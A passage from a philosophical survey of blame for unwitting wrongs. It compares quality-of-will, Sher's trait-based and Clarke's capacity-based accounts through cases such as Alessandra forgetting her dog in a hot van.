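The comparison person must not share any cruelty, greed, arrogance or lack of empathy that Pepsi has, or any racism or misogyny that made Pepsi oblivious to the danger to the workers in that department. He also doesn't share Pepsi's moral beliefs if, for example, Pepsi thinks self-interest is the highest good. He generally shares Pepsi's factual beliefs, such as how much pressure a furnace can take, because people can be innocently wrong about facts. But he doesn't share mistakes that a concerned owner with Pepsi's abilities and responsibilities would have corrected.

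Ingram's principle is that a trait cannot excuse if it consists in indifference or hostility to moral reasons. Diabetes has nothing to do with what a person thinks or wants, so a woman whose low blood sugar leaves her too listless to offer an arthritic man her seat on the metro isn't indifferent to his needs. The principle applies whether or not a trait has a physical cause. If all mental states are brain states, as materialists hold, then contempt is as much a brain state as depression is, and a biochemical explanation alone can't make either an excuse.

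Even traits that the comparison person would normally share with Pepsi may have to change. Ingram says that if Pepsi was tired because he didn't care enough to be fit for an important meeting, the comparison person should have had a proper night's sleep. Westen makes a related point that someone with proper values takes precautions against faults he can compensate for. A forgetful owner who cared about his workers, for example, might keep a list of safety questions for every meeting. The comparison person would then have Pepsi's memory but wouldn't rely on it. So we have to imagine what concern would have led Pepsi to do before the meeting as well as during it, and the answer becomes less certain the further back we go.

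Westen says his test holds people only to what they can control or compensate for. Alexander and Ferzan reply that people may have no more control over how much they care than over their other traits. Ingram avoids this objection because, like Arpaly, he doesn't ground blame in control. That keeps the test simple, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks it's unfair to blame Pepsi for a lack of concern he didn't choose.

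Jurors would also have to sort traits as Ingram does, and there is some evidence that people naturally sort them differently. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave American participants eleven fictional legal cases and listed fifteen features of each defendant, such as being timid, being a software engineer or having grabbed a revolver. One group of 150 people rated how relevant, controllable or normal these features were. In a second experiment, with 200 people, some participants chose the features that a reasonable person in the defendant's situation would share with him, and others chose the features that would be different.

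Participants carried over 59% of the features and marked only 6% as different, nearly all of them actions. They tended to keep what was normal and change what was abnormal and under the defendant's control. Wu and colleagues asked other participants whether the standard should include particular personal traits, and their answers were sharply divided. The researchers did not single out concern for others or ask about blame, so their experiments don't test Ingram's proposal directly. But the results suggest that jurors without instructions would mostly correct what Pepsi did at the meeting and keep his character the same. A judge would have to tell them explicitly to replace only his concern.

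### What a single failure is evidence of

The comparison person helps explain what it means for a failure to come from lack of concern. But to apply the test to a real person, we need evidence of how much she cares and what she would have noticed. Arpaly stresses the same distinction in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*. She says the quality-of-will view is an account of what makes people blameworthy, but doesn't supply criteria for identifying who is blameworthy.

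She illustrates this with two historians. Ophelia emails Amina to ask about an article, and Amina puts off replying while she tries to remember the title, then forgets. Ophelia is angry, and says Amina would have remembered if the email had come from someone famous. Gail, the department's administrator, disagrees, because Amina also forgets emails from famous people and emails about her own tenure case, and loses cheques made out to her. Ophelia and Gail agree that it matters whether Amina would have replied if she had cared more, but they disagree about whether she would have.

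Gail relies on what Arpaly calls the self-interest heuristic, which is to ask whether the person behaves the same way when her own interests are at stake. Since most people care about their own interests, someone who neglects her own too is probably just absent-minded. The heuristic fails for people who don't care much about themselves. A man who insults his superiors as freely as he insults everyone else may be socially inept, or he may value being a rebel more than his career.

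An example with invented numbers shows how much we can infer from a single failure. Suppose that 10% of people are indifferent, and that they miss a certain hazard 40% of the time, while people with adequate concern miss it 5% of the time. Suppose the two groups are otherwise alike. If 1,000 people each face the hazard once, we should expect the following.

| Invented example | People | Miss the hazard | Miss it, but would have noticed with adequate concern |
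|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequate concern | 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 85 | 35 |

Of the 85 people who miss the hazard, 40 are indifferent. So if all we know about someone is that she missed it, the probability that she is indifferent rises from 10% to about 47%. She is still slightly more likely to care as much as she should, because people with adequate concern outnumber indifferent people nine to one, while indifferent people are only eight times as likely to miss the hazard.

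The probability that indifference caused her to miss it is lower, at about 41%. If the 100 indifferent people had cared enough, 5 of them would still have missed the hazard, because 5% of people with adequate concern miss it. Subtracting those 5 from the 40 who missed it leaves 35, and 35 out of 85 is about 41%. We may think badly of those 5 people for their indifference, but it did not cause them to miss the hazard. The same is true of Tim when the argument is so absorbing that anyone would have taken the pen.

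The subtraction assumes that concern never causes anyone to miss the hazard, but some people might worry so much about others that they stop watching what is in front of them. Then some of the 5 who would have missed the hazard with adequate concern might not be among the 40 who did miss it. If none of the 5 were among the 40, all 40 misses would depend on indifference and the figure would again be 47%. So we can tell from these numbers alone only that the probability is between 41% and 47%.

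The 5% is an average, so Ophelia is in effect judging Amina by the rate for people with ordinary memories. Gail's evidence suggests that this rate may not fit Amina. Suppose Amina forgets 40% of the emails she badly wants to answer, and wouldn't forget many more if she were indifferent. Then her forgetting Ophelia's email is almost no evidence of how much she cares, and the probability that she is indifferent should stay close to 10%.

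### Traits that are partly concern

In this test, we change a person's concern and keep everything else the same, but some traits may come partly from a lack of concern. Suppose Pepsi is impatient and cuts off anyone who raises a complication. This may be partly temperament and partly because he thinks his employees' worries don't matter. If the comparison person keeps all of the impatience, we excuse Pepsi partly because of his own indifference. If the comparison person loses all of it, we blame Pepsi partly for his temperament. We would have to remove only the impatience that comes from indifference, but to do that we must already know how much of his behaviour indifference explains, which is what we were using the test to find out.

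False beliefs can also have mixed causes. Arpaly uses the philosopher David Pears's distinction between hot irrationality, which comes from emotion or desire, and cold irrationality, which doesn't. A man with schizophrenia who attacks someone he believes is the devil shows no ill will. If a man believes wild conspiracy theories about Jews because he hates them, his irrationality is a symptom of the hatred and doesn't excuse him. But hatred might incline someone to such a theory while a neurological condition determines whether it becomes a psychotic delusion. In that case, it is hard to say what the comparison person should believe.

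These cases are a reason to treat the result as a matter of degree. We can imagine several comparison people, each with a little more or less of the doubtful trait, and see whether the answer changes. If a man who was like Pepsi but cared about his workers would have asked about their safety however impatient he was, the impatience doesn't matter. If the answer depends on exactly how impatient we imagine him to be, the test hasn't settled whether the lapse came from lack of concern.

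### Two sufficient causes

Suppose that Pepsi does not care about the workers at all, and that his blood sugar is so low that no one in his condition would have worked out the danger. The comparison person has the same low blood sugar and misses the danger too, so under the test Pepsi is not to blame. That seems right if he was too ill to follow the meeting. But perhaps he followed it well enough to ask about the savings, and never thought about the workers because they didn't interest him. If he had tried to think about them, he would have become too muddled to work out the danger. In this version his indifference kept him ignorant, and he passes the test only because his low blood sugar would have kept him ignorant anyway.

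Montminy's condition, that a person would have known if he had had an appropriate quality of will, gives the same result because it makes the same comparison. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account of causation does better, because Pepsi's lack of interest in the workers can be part of the process they describe even though his blood sugar would also have been enough to cause his failure. The comparison person is therefore more useful as evidence of what caused a failure than as a way to define what causing it means.

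A related disagreement affects what we should conclude when we can't tell what caused a lapse. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) attributes to Holly Smith the view that a person is culpable only if a reprehensible set of desires and aversions gave rise to the wrong act. On this view, someone who blames Pepsi has to show that such a set gave rise to Pepsi's act. Goodrich proposes instead that acting wrongly can be enough to make someone culpable unless he has an excuse, and that good motives can be an excuse. That would make it harder for Pepsi to escape blame in a doubtful case. But Ruth would also need an excuse, which departs from the usual quality-of-will view that a mere lapse leaves nothing to excuse.

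### When noticing is a matter of chance

In the table, the 35 people are particular individuals who would have noticed the hazard if they had cared. But whether a person notices something may be partly a matter of chance, even given everything true of her and her surroundings. If so, we can't say that a particular indifferent person would have noticed the hazard if she had cared, only that her chance of missing it would have been 5% instead of 40%.

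One response is to blame her according to how much her indifference raised the risk. This treats all 40 indifferent people who missed the hazard alike, which seems fair if nothing distinguishes the 35 from the other 5. But we can then no longer claim that her indifference made the difference on this occasion, and a court would need to decide how large an increase in risk is enough to reach a verdict. Arpaly's measure of indifference suits such cases better than a yes-or-no test because it comes in degrees.

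### Impairments and indifference

Gideon Rosen describes a man called Kleinbart, at dinner with his wife and friends, who tells what he thinks is an amusing story about the couple's home life. The story becomes more and more personal, and Kleinbart carries on even though the other guests can see that his wife is increasingly distressed. In *Ignorance, Impairment and Quality of Will*, Hartford and Stein (2024) compare three versions of him. In one he is autistic and often misses social cues. In another he has narcissistic personality disorder, which developed in a childhood with a cruel and authoritarian father. In the last he has no disorder but doesn't care about his wife. Hartford and Stein think most people will blame the autistic Kleinbart least and the uncaring one most, and will have mixed feelings about the narcissist.

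They explain this by distinguishing difficulty that comes from a person's moral attitudes (internal) from difficulty that doesn't (external). The autistic Kleinbart finds it hard to notice his wife's distress however much he loves her, so missing it is poor evidence that he doesn't care. The uncaring Kleinbart may find it just as hard, but only because he doesn't care. Using the comparison person leads to the same verdicts, because he shares the first Kleinbart's autism, and so could easily miss the distress, but not the second Kleinbart's indifference.

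The narcissist is a harder case. Matthew Lamb argues that impaired concern can itself excuse a person if he isn't at fault for it and overcoming it would take more than anyone could reasonably expect of him. Hartford and Stein reply that both conditions may also hold for the uncaring husband. In Rosen's example, the husband's feelings for his wife faded over the years as his serotonin levels fell, despite some effort to revive them. If he told her how hard he found it to care about her, she might reasonably resent him more.

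This is a good reply to Lamb, but it has an awkward result for the quality-of-will view. The narcissist would probably have noticed if he had not lacked empathy, so the test finds him blameworthy. Hartford and Stein attribute our mixed feelings about him to the external difficulty of his childhood, which helped to produce his present internal difficulty. They also allow that we may simply feel sorry for him as a child and still blame him fully as an adult. If his childhood does reduce the blame, then blame depends on something besides his present concern. Otherwise, our mixed feelings are no evidence that he is less blameworthy than the uncaring husband.

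Depression can hide concern without removing it, which raises a different problem. Arpaly describes Seth, who is severely depressed and misses a meeting he has a moral reason to attend. He doesn't believe going would be useless, and there is nothing he would rather do. A lazy man, by contrast, misses the same meeting because he would rather watch television. Arpaly suggests that Seth has a gut-level expectation that nothing he does will do any good. She compares him to a woman who is too frightened to step onto a glass bridge but happily lets her children run across it. The woman doesn't believe the bridge will break, yet part of her expects to fall.

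The explanation fits Seth's failure to act, and it might extend to failures to notice. If Seth were having lunch with Joan, he might not look closely at how she was, because he expected to be unable to help her. The comparison person has the same depression and might do no better, so Seth has at least a partial excuse. But Arpaly's usual signs of caring are acting, feeling and noticing accordingly, and severe depression can weaken all three at once. Seth also misses meetings that matter to his own career, so the self-interest heuristic rules out ordinary selfishness, but someone who had stopped caring about anything, including himself, would miss them too. How he treated people before he became ill and how he treats them after he recovers would be better evidence.

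## Sher's case for blaming mere absentmindedness

In *Who Knew? Responsibility without Awareness* (2009), George Sher argues that people can be responsible for wrongs they don't know they are committing, even if they mean no harm and did nothing wrong beforehand. He rejects the quality-of-will view's claim that nobody is blameworthy for a mere lapse.

### Alessandra and the other cases

Alessandra drives to school to collect her children, with the family's border collie, Bathsheba, in the back of the van. The day is very hot, but collecting the children has never taken long, so she leaves the dog in the van. Inside, she learns of bad behaviour, an ill-judged punishment and a school office that has made matters worse. She spends several hours angrily sorting this out and forgets about Bathsheba. When the family gets back to the van, the dog is unconscious from the heat.

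Sher thinks we would blame Alessandra. But nothing in the story suggests that she is indifferent to the dog or the children who love it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the strain of an unusual afternoon made her forget, though by stipulation the strain wasn't great enough to excuse her. So if she is blameworthy, a mere lapse can be enough for blame.

Simkulet (2014), in *In Control*, discusses all nine of Sher's cases. Three are lapses of attention. One is Alessandra's. In the other two, Julian, a ferry pilot, is daydreaming about his girlfriend when he runs onto rocks he knew about, and Wren, a soldier on guard duty, twice shakes herself awake and then falls asleep. Another three are cases of poor judgment. Joliet, alone at home and terrified of burglars, hears a noise, creeps downstairs with a gun and shoots the intruder, who turns out to be her son, home early for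 the holidays. Scout, 23, is looking after her sister's baby, who has been crying for hours. When nothing else works, she gives the baby fruit juice mixed with vodka, and the baby is hospitalised with alcohol poisoning. Father Poteet pulls onto a motorway in front of a lorry, wrongly thinking there is room, and causes a serious accident.

Alessandra knew about the dog and the heat, and would have acted at once if she had thought of them. Joliet and Scout were thinking hard about the noise and the baby, but reached the wrong conclusion. In Sher's last three cases, the person lacks moral insight. In one, Ryland is so self-absorbed that she tells a joke mocking childless, disabled and bankrupt people without realising that some of her listeners are in those situations. Ryland is a poor counterexample to the quality-of-will view, because her self-absorption may be a lack of concern for other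 people. Alessandra, Joliet and Scout are stronger counterexamples, since nothing suggests that they cared too little about the dog, the son or the baby.

### The searchlight view

Sher argues against what he calls the searchlight view, on which consciousness is like a beam of light and a person is responsible only for the features of her act that the beam falls on. Alessandra was conscious of the dispute at the school but not of the dog. The reviewer of Sher's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the nine cases don't refute the view on their own, because some volitionists are willing to give up the many ordinary judgments that conflict with it. So Sher also examines why people find the view attractive.

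Sher considers two arguments for the view that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. The first is that responsibility is a practical notion that belongs to the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and such a person can take into account only what she is aware of. The second, which appeals to control as Alexander and Ferzan do, is that blaming people for what they aren't aware of is unfair.

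According to Sher, both arguments confuse the "engaged perspective" of a person who is acting with the "detached perspective" of people who consider her act from outside. While Alessandra is arguing at the school, she can't take into account a dog she has forgotten. But other people can see that the dog was in the van the whole time and that she should have remembered it. Kimberly Ferzan notes in her review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, that Alessandra can see this too when she looks back.

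Sher replies to the charge of unfairness that moral and rational demands constantly influence people who aren't thinking about them. Ferzan mentions the examples of the rules of logic, the person to whom it never occurs to lie, and the person who is kind by reflex. Sher argues that if a demand can guide someone without her being conscious of it, then it applies to more of her than her conscious mind.

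The distinction between standpoints answers the first argument well, because people judging Alessandra have no reason to consider only what was on her mind. But it doesn't show when they should blame her for what she missed. McChesney and Doucet (2019), in *Culpable Ignorance and Mental Disorders*, describe Rosa, who serves a guest sugar that an assassin laced with arsenic during the night. The guest dies. Looking back, everyone can see that the sugar was poisoned, but nobody blames Rosa. A volitionist can also judge Alessandra from outside, with all the facts, including the fact that she didn't know.

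### What connects a person to her lapse

Sher agrees that Alessandra should have known, which is the natural way to distinguish her from Rosa, but he thinks this is not enough to explain how she is responsible. Alessandra has broken one norm, about looking after the dog, without realising it. Saying that she should have known means that she has also broken a second norm, about remembering the dog, also without realising it. If it was puzzling how she could be responsible for breaking one norm unawares, adding another doesn't help. Sher concludes that something must connect the failure to her and make it her own.

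Sher proposes a condition for someone who voluntarily does something wrong or foolish and meets every requirement for responsibility that has nothing to do with knowledge. Such a person is responsible for the act's wrongness or foolishness if and only if he either (1) is aware, when he acts, that the act is wrong or foolish, or (2) is unaware of this despite having evidence for it, and his failure to recognise it both "falls below some applicable standard" and is "caused by the interaction of some combination of his constitutive attitudes, dispositions, and traits".

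Later in the book, Sher adds that people who do the right or prudent thing without realising it are responsible for its rightness if they have taken in enough of the evidence to act on it. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he added this to cover Huckleberry Finn.

Sher uses "constitutive traits" to mean the psychological and physical states that together sustain a person's usual ways of thinking and deciding. They include her values and beliefs, what she tends to notice, her willingness to take risks, how fast and accurately she draws inferences, and even the brain mechanisms behind her thoughts. A constitutive trait doesn't have to be one she approves of, or one that makes her better or worse than other people.

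Benchimol (2012), in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, traces this idea to Sher's disagreement with David Hume. Hume thought that an act reflects on a person only if it comes from something lasting in her character. Sher agrees that the act must come from her character, but he rejects Hume's further requirement that the trait behind a blameworthy act be bad. He describes Celeste, a kind woman with a new enthusiasm for complete honesty. When she meets someone who is plain and self-conscious about it, she launches into a speech about facing up to the misfortune of being ugly. Sher thinks Celeste is to blame for the speech even though she is a good person.

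Alessandra meets each part of the condition. Nobody forced her to leave the dog or to stay inside for hours, so she acted voluntarily, at least in the ordinary sense. She didn't realise she was doing anything wrong, but she had evidence that she was, because she had put Bathsheba in the van herself and knew how hot it was.

Sher uses "norms of recognition" to decide whether Alessandra fell below a standard. Under these norms, a person should recognise a fact if she can and if she needs to do so to fulfil her duty. Alessandra had to remember the dog to look after it, and Sher says she could have remembered if she would have done so in an appropriate range of other situations. It's hard to say which situations belong in that range. She would nearly always remember on ordinary afternoons at the school, but she might hardly ever remember on afternoons with a dispute as absorbing as this one.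 If the range consists of afternoons like that, it is doubtful that she could have remembered.

The last part of the condition concerns what made her forget. Sher mentions her solicitude for her children, her anxiety about conflict, and her tendency to concentrate on whatever is in front of her. These traits affect how she thinks every day, so Sher counts the failure as her own. None of them is a moral flaw, and her solicitude is a good trait, but that doesn't matter to his argument. Leaving the dog in the heat was the bad thing that happened that afternoon, and her traits explain why she was the one who did it.

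The condition also clarifies what would excuse Scout. If she had never come across anything to suggest that alcohol might harm a baby, she would have had no evidence and would not be responsible. But she is 23 and presumably knows what vodka does to adults, which should have made her wonder whether it could harm a baby.

Ruth is responsible too, on this account. Joan's untouched food and flat remark were evidence, Ruth could have noticed them, and her habit of dwelling on unsolved problems explains why she didn't. Colin is responsible in the same way, but his failure is explained by indifference.

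It is less clear that Sher can explain why Colin seems worse. Benchimol quotes an earlier book, *In Praise of Blame*, where Sher claims that the blame a good person deserves for an act depends only on how badly she acted. If the same is true of everyone, and Colin and Ruth treated Joan equally badly at lunch, they deserve equal blame for it. Sher thinks people can deserve blame for bad traits as well as bad acts, so he can blame Colin separately for his indifference. But Joan surely resents how Colin treated her at lunch, not just the sort of man he is.

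### Whether the wrong came earlier

Simkulet defends the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and he thinks Sher blames Alessandra for the wrong thing. She knew that a hot van is dangerous, and she regularly left the dog in one to save herself trouble. Simkulet argues that leaving a baby there would be appalling even if she came back after five minutes and the baby was unharmed. He concludes that Alessandra is mainly to blame for knowingly taking the risk, and that forgetting the dog adds comparatively little.

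He finds similar choices in other cases. Julian should have set an alarm, Wren should have used her training to keep herself awake, and Father Poteet should have left the lorry more room. He says Scout either knew she was endangering the baby or was so unusually ignorant that she isn't to blame. He doesn't blame Joliet, since he assumes for the sake of argument that it is permissible to shoot burglars, and she sincerely believed she was shooting one.

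Sher had already argued in his book that this kind of explanation doesn't work for Alessandra, because she couldn't have predicted the dispute at the school. If leaving a dog in the van for a couple of minutes is acceptable, she made no wrong choice when she went in. Whether it is acceptable depends on how hot it was, and Sher made his argument harder to defend by making the day very hot. Still, Simkulet's explanation has the odd result that Alessandra was almost as blameworthy on the other hot afternoons, when she took the same risk but was back in five minutes. It seems more natural to blame her for the hours in which she forgot the dog.

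The explanation also doesn't apply to every lapse, since Ruth put nobody at risk by sitting down to lunch with Joan. In Scout's case, the most likely possibility is that she knew enough to work out the danger but, after hours of the baby's crying, didn't. Sher's condition covers this possibility, which Simkulet's alternatives leave out.

### Causing and expressing

Many of Sher's critics accept that Alessandra's traits caused her lapse but deny that this makes her blameworthy. Angela Smith agrees with Sher that people can be directly responsible for failing to notice or remember things, but she thinks the failure must be rationally connected to what the person judges important. If a man forgets a friend's birthday because he doesn't think the friendship matters much, his forgetting expresses that judgment. Alessandra's forgetting Bathsheba didn't come from a judgment that the dog was unimportant.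 The legal theorists Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd make a related complaint. They find it obvious why it matters that someone chose to do wrong, but not why it should matter that the psychology behind her usual choices also produced something she didn't choose.

Benchimol develops the point using the example of Father Poteet. He supposes that Poteet trusts his split-second decisions, gets nervous when he has to deliberate at length, and believes that assertive driving is safer. These traits might together explain why Poteet pulled out, but none of them is a moral fault. Benchimol says that Poteet made a bad decision, but that if nothing bad about him led to it, it's unclear why we should think worse of him and not just of the decision.

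Sher replies that the traits in question are the ones that make someone a responsible agent. The same states that led Alessandra to forget the dog also enable her to think, plan and respond to reasons. When we blame her, he says, we are reacting to the whole person as the source of the failure. In his view, the act is bad and is attributable to her because those states caused it, so he sees no need to claim that it expresses anything bad about her.

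This position is consistent, but a purely causal link can connect a person to failures that nobody would blame her for. Suppose Alessandra is so worried about her children that she runs up the school steps, trips and hits her head, and in her dazed state forgets the dog. Her solicitude was again one of the causes. Sher can answer that she couldn't have remembered the dog after such a blow, so she didn't fall below any standard. This is a good answer, but it makes blame depend on what she was able to do rather than on where the failure came from. Sher's list of constitutive traits is also so long that when someone fails to notice something she could have noticed, one of her traits will nearly always be part of the reason. The requirement about traits therefore excuses very few people whom the standard wouldn't excuse anyway, which leaves Sher's view close to Clarke's.

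Benchimol also argues that the requirement is too strict. Henrietta, who has never broken a rule, follows another car through the gate of a car park to avoid paying, and is astonished at herself afterwards. Nothing in her usual psychology explains the act, yet she is plainly responsible for it. Sher can reply that Henrietta knew what she was doing, and that his condition requires no further connection between a person and her act when she is aware that it is wrong.

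### Lapses that come from a mental disorder

McChesney and Doucet think some people who are blameworthy under Sher's condition should be excused. They point out that some mental disorders are lasting parts of how a person thinks and feels, so they count as constitutive traits in Sher's sense. These disorders can also keep people from noticing things. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may find it hard to stay focused, and someone with generalised anxiety disorder may be unable to stop worries from interrupting what she is doing. Depression and autism can have the same effect. If one of these traits causes someone to miss something she had evidence for, she seems to be responsible on Sher's account. But most of us would stop resenting a friend for forgetting a birthday once we learned that he was clinically depressed.

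McChesney and Doucet object that Sher doesn't distinguish traits that make a person responsible for her ignorance from traits that excuse it. They don't claim that people with these disorders are less than full moral agents. Someone with depression can still do wrong for reasons unrelated to the depression, and can be to blame for that like anyone else.

One could make that distinction by counting a trait as part of a person only if she would endorse it on reflection. Depression would then often not count, since many people who have it regard it as something imposed on them. McChesney and Doucet reject this test because many lazy and thoughtless people wish they were different, and that wish doesn't excuse them. Many autistic people would also still be blameworthy under the test for missing someone's distress, because they regard autism as part of who they are and are proud of it.

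Sher could give a better reply by appealing to his requirement that the person could have known. According to Ferzan, he introduced this requirement to deal with worries such as blind people being unable to see and paranoid people being unable to act rationally. If depression had left Alessandra unable to keep the dog in mind, she would not have fallen below the standard, whatever part her traits played.

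However, McChesney and Doucet are mostly talking about people who could have noticed but would have found it harder than others do. To excuse them, Sher would have to say that the standard drops as noticing becomes harder, which he can do because he already thinks the standard depends on a person's cognitive capacities. But he also says that anxiety about conflict is one of the traits that caused Alessandra to forget. Moderate anxiety would then count against her by connecting her to her failure, while severe anxiety would excuse her.

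This isn't necessarily a contradiction. We expect a man with a slightly weak back to help carry a sofa and excuse a man with a badly injured one, even though the difference between them is one of degree. But if Sher argues this way, whether a person is excused depends on how hard it was for her to notice, and it makes no difference that her traits made it hard.

Like Hartford and Stein, McChesney and Doucet would instead excuse these people because their lapses don't show too little concern. They say that tiredness and stress can affect people in the same way, which suggests that Alessandra should be excused too. Someone who is sure that Alessandra is to blame can agree that people with depression should be excused but reject McChesney and Doucet's reason for excusing them.

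### How deep the responsibility goes

Talbert (2011), in *Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility*, agrees with many of Sher's main conclusions but worries that his account might justify only "a relatively superficial form of responsibility". Similarly, the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that Julian is certainly responsible for running the ferry onto the rocks, but that this might mean he should lose his credentials as a pilot, or that his friends should think differently of him. People who agree that Julian is responsible may mean different things by it. Ferzan asks in what sense we blame Alessandra, and whether we blame her act, her character or her whole constitution.

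Simkulet states the worry more aggressively. He imagines that scientists grow a woman, Francine, in a vat and give her vicious traits that later cause her to act viciously. He says we might have to lock her up, as we might isolate someone with the plague, but she deserves blame no more than the plague victim does. He thinks Sher is committed to saying that she does deserve blame.

Part of this objection is easy to answer on Sher's behalf. A person with the plague hasn't fallen short of any standard by being ill, whereas Alessandra had evidence, could have remembered and didn't. She did something wrong, and she is capable of recognising that and apologising for it. Sher also clearly means more than that such people are a nuisance, since he says we would certainly blame Father Poteet and might even punish him.

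But a person can be at fault, and not merely dangerous, without deserving resentment. Suppose a chess player misses a win in two moves because she is impatient and always rushes when she is ahead. She had the evidence, and she fell below her own standard because of traits that are thoroughly hers. We can criticise her, and she can be annoyed with herself, but nobody would resent her for it.

Sher's condition covers the chess player's mistake, since he states it for foolish acts as well as wrong ones. Alessandra's failure is therefore hers through the same connection that makes the chess player's mistake hers. The only difference is that Alessandra did something morally wrong. Sher can reply that this difference makes resentment fitting toward Alessandra but not toward the chess player. A defender of the quality-of-will view will say that resentment responds to how a person regards others,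 and that in this respect Alessandra is no worse than the chess player. The nine cases don't settle this disagreement, because people who call Alessandra responsible may have either kind of criticism in mind.

### Whether responsible agency has to be conscious

Before the book, Sher discussed the same cases in an article, "Out of Control" (2006), in which he still accepted that responsibility requires control. He argued that people like Alessandra do have control in a sense, because their failures come from beliefs, desires and attitudes that are fully their own, even if some are unconscious. Neil Levy objected that this explains why Alessandra forgot the dog but doesn't show that she controlled whether she forgot. Levy says that controlling something means guiding it, and that a person can't guide her conduct by a thought she isn't having.

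Levy is right about this. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Sher (2008) admitted that "control" was an awkward word here, but he defended the idea behind it. He also insisted that he was not joining the attributionists, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if it expresses her real self. In *Who Knew?* he no longer requires control. Benchimol reports that Sher dropped the requirement because he came to accept that controlling one's conduct means being conscious of what one is doing.

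Levy also has an argument that doesn't depend on control. He describes Eileen and Eleanor, who are psychologically alike. Both have campaigned against racism, and both have a slight unconscious preference for white faces. They know about this preference and can keep it from affecting their actions as long as they pay attention. One day, through no fault of her own, Eileen is too distracted to do this and treats someone unfairly. Levy thinks it would be unfair to blame her, since only bad luck separates her from Eleanor.

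He supports this with a theory of consciousness that is popular among psychologists and neuroscientists. On this theory, conscious information is available to many parts of the mind at once, and all of them can then influence what the person does. When Eileen acts without thinking, a small part of her mind produces the act, and the values she has campaigned for have no influence on it. Levy concludes that an act belongs to a person in a deep sense only if conscious thought contributed to it, either at the time or earlier, when she was forming the habits behind it. He allows that Alessandra may be responsible in this way, but says Sher doesn't tell us enough about her to know.

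The argument directly challenges Sher's claim that in blaming Alessandra we react to the whole person. Sher could answer that Eileen rejects her bias, while Alessandra would never disown her care for her children. That difference is real, but Alessandra also cares about the dog, and that afternoon this care had no effect on what she did. A lapse of this kind happens when something a person cares about drops out of her thinking, so it's hard to see the whole person as its source.

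Levy's requirement has its own problem, though. Suppose a woman grabs a stranger's arm as he stumbles into the road. She hasn't thought about it, and may never have set out to become the sort of person who does such things. Most people would say that she acted kindly and deserves credit, but on Levy's view she doesn't, unless a conscious choice lies somewhere behind the reflex. Sher can point out that such reflexes are a large part of what we admire in people, and that if we credit people for what they do without thinking, we need a reason not to blame them for their unthinking failures. Arpaly has such a reason, because the woman's reflex shows concern for the stranger and Alessandra's lapse shows no lack of concern for the dog. Levy can't use this reason, since he thinks that without conscious thought, neither the reflex nor the lapse is deeply the person's own.

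## Capacity and competence as grounds for blaming well-meaning people

Sher explains Alessandra's lapse by her traits, but his account turned out to depend mostly on whether she could have remembered the dog. Defenders of capacity views base blame on that ability. They say Alessandra can be blameworthy for forgetting if she could easily have remembered and nothing was stopping her, whatever in her character made her forget.

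### Having an ability and not using it

In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke examines failures at things that are easy for a person, given her abilities and circumstances. One of his main examples is again Ann, who missed the stop sign and killed a passenger.

Clarke argues that Ann was able to notice the sign, because she has normal eyesight and normal powers of attention. Noticing it was also easy, since drivers like her see and obey such signs every day. Something masks an ability when it stops the ability from working without removing it, as stress can stop a good driver from concentrating. Nothing masked Ann's ability, since she was sober and under no special strain. She did not use it as well as she should have, because too much of her attention was on her work. This failure wronged the passenger, who had a claim on her not to be killed in this way. Clarke concludes, without any premise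 about how much Ann cares about other people, that she is blameworthy and that the passenger's family can fittingly be angry with her.

The argument draws on Joseph Raz's idea of a person's "domain of secure competence", the things she can do without first working out her chances of success. A practised driver doesn't wonder whether she will manage to see the next sign. Raz thinks that people's sense of who they are depends partly on being reliable in this way, so someone who disowned her failures within the domain would be denying something about herself. He makes an exception for failures that occur while a person's powers are suspended, for example by sleep.

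Raz is explaining responsibility, though, and the chess player who missed an easy win doesn't deserve moral blame, even though she also failed at something within her competence. Gunnar Björnsson, who defends the quality-of-will view, says that such failures merit only "skill blame", like being annoyed with yourself over a maths puzzle. He thinks guilt and indignation are fitting only when a person cares too little about what is morally important. Clarke replies that Ann killed someone, which is different from making a mistake in a maths quiz.

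Julie Tannenbaum accepts that Ann's failure is more serious than a slip in a quiz but still thinks it deserves no blame. In what she calls a "mere moral failure", a person doesn't do what she is obliged to do, but not because of any blameworthy attitude or trait. Tannenbaum thinks such a person has not acted wrongly, though the person may owe the victims something. It is also appropriate for the person to feel bad, but the appropriate feeling isn't guilt and has no ordinary name.

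Clarke answers that Ann wronged the dead passenger by failing to meet a claim he had on her, and that wronging people is a way of doing wrong. This seems right as far as it goes, but the guest who died from Rosa's poisoned sugar had a claim too, and nobody blames Rosa. Clarke can distinguish the two women because Ann was in a position to see that she was doing something dangerous and Rosa was not. The case against Ann therefore depends on the view that a wrong together with an unused ability is enough to justify resentment, and Tannenbaum and Björnsson reject that view.

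### A fault of will that is not a fault of concern

Clarke thinks the people in his examples are blameworthy, even though they cared as much as they should, because something went wrong in what "may fairly be called the will". He does not think every unused ability matters for blame.

Ann wants to drive safely, and we need not suppose that she cares more about her work problem. She fails to put what she wants into practice. Clarke calls this an executive failure rather than a motivational one. He also describes Gary Watson's example of a father who sets off one very hot morning to take his baby to a child-care centre on his way to work. He has never taken her before. She sleeps in the back while he thinks about his lecture, and he drives straight to campus and leaves her in the car. He never prefers going straight to work to dropping her off. He still intends to take her to the centre, and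 he would be horrified to know what he was doing. Santiago Amaya and John Doris call such lapses "performance mistakes". They think it is often reasonable to hold people responsible for them, though no moral defect explains them.

Bob goes wrong earlier, when he decides to let his son walk the dog. When his son offers, Bob pauses the television, asks where the boy will go, and reminds him to clean up after the dog. He is pleased that his son wants to help, and because he is thinking about that, he doesn't think about the times the dog has been aggressive. Clarke says that Bob's decision is irrational given what Bob knows. He says the same of Ann's inattention, given that she values driving safely, and of the father's failure to carry out his intention.

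By contrast, an attentive person who is trying to keep a valuable vase safe and drops it anyway is not morally to blame. He was clumsy, but he wanted to do the right thing, decided to do it and was concentrating on it. Clarke therefore describes his view as lying between two extremes, since he thinks people can be to blame for some failures of memory and attention but not for mere clumsiness.

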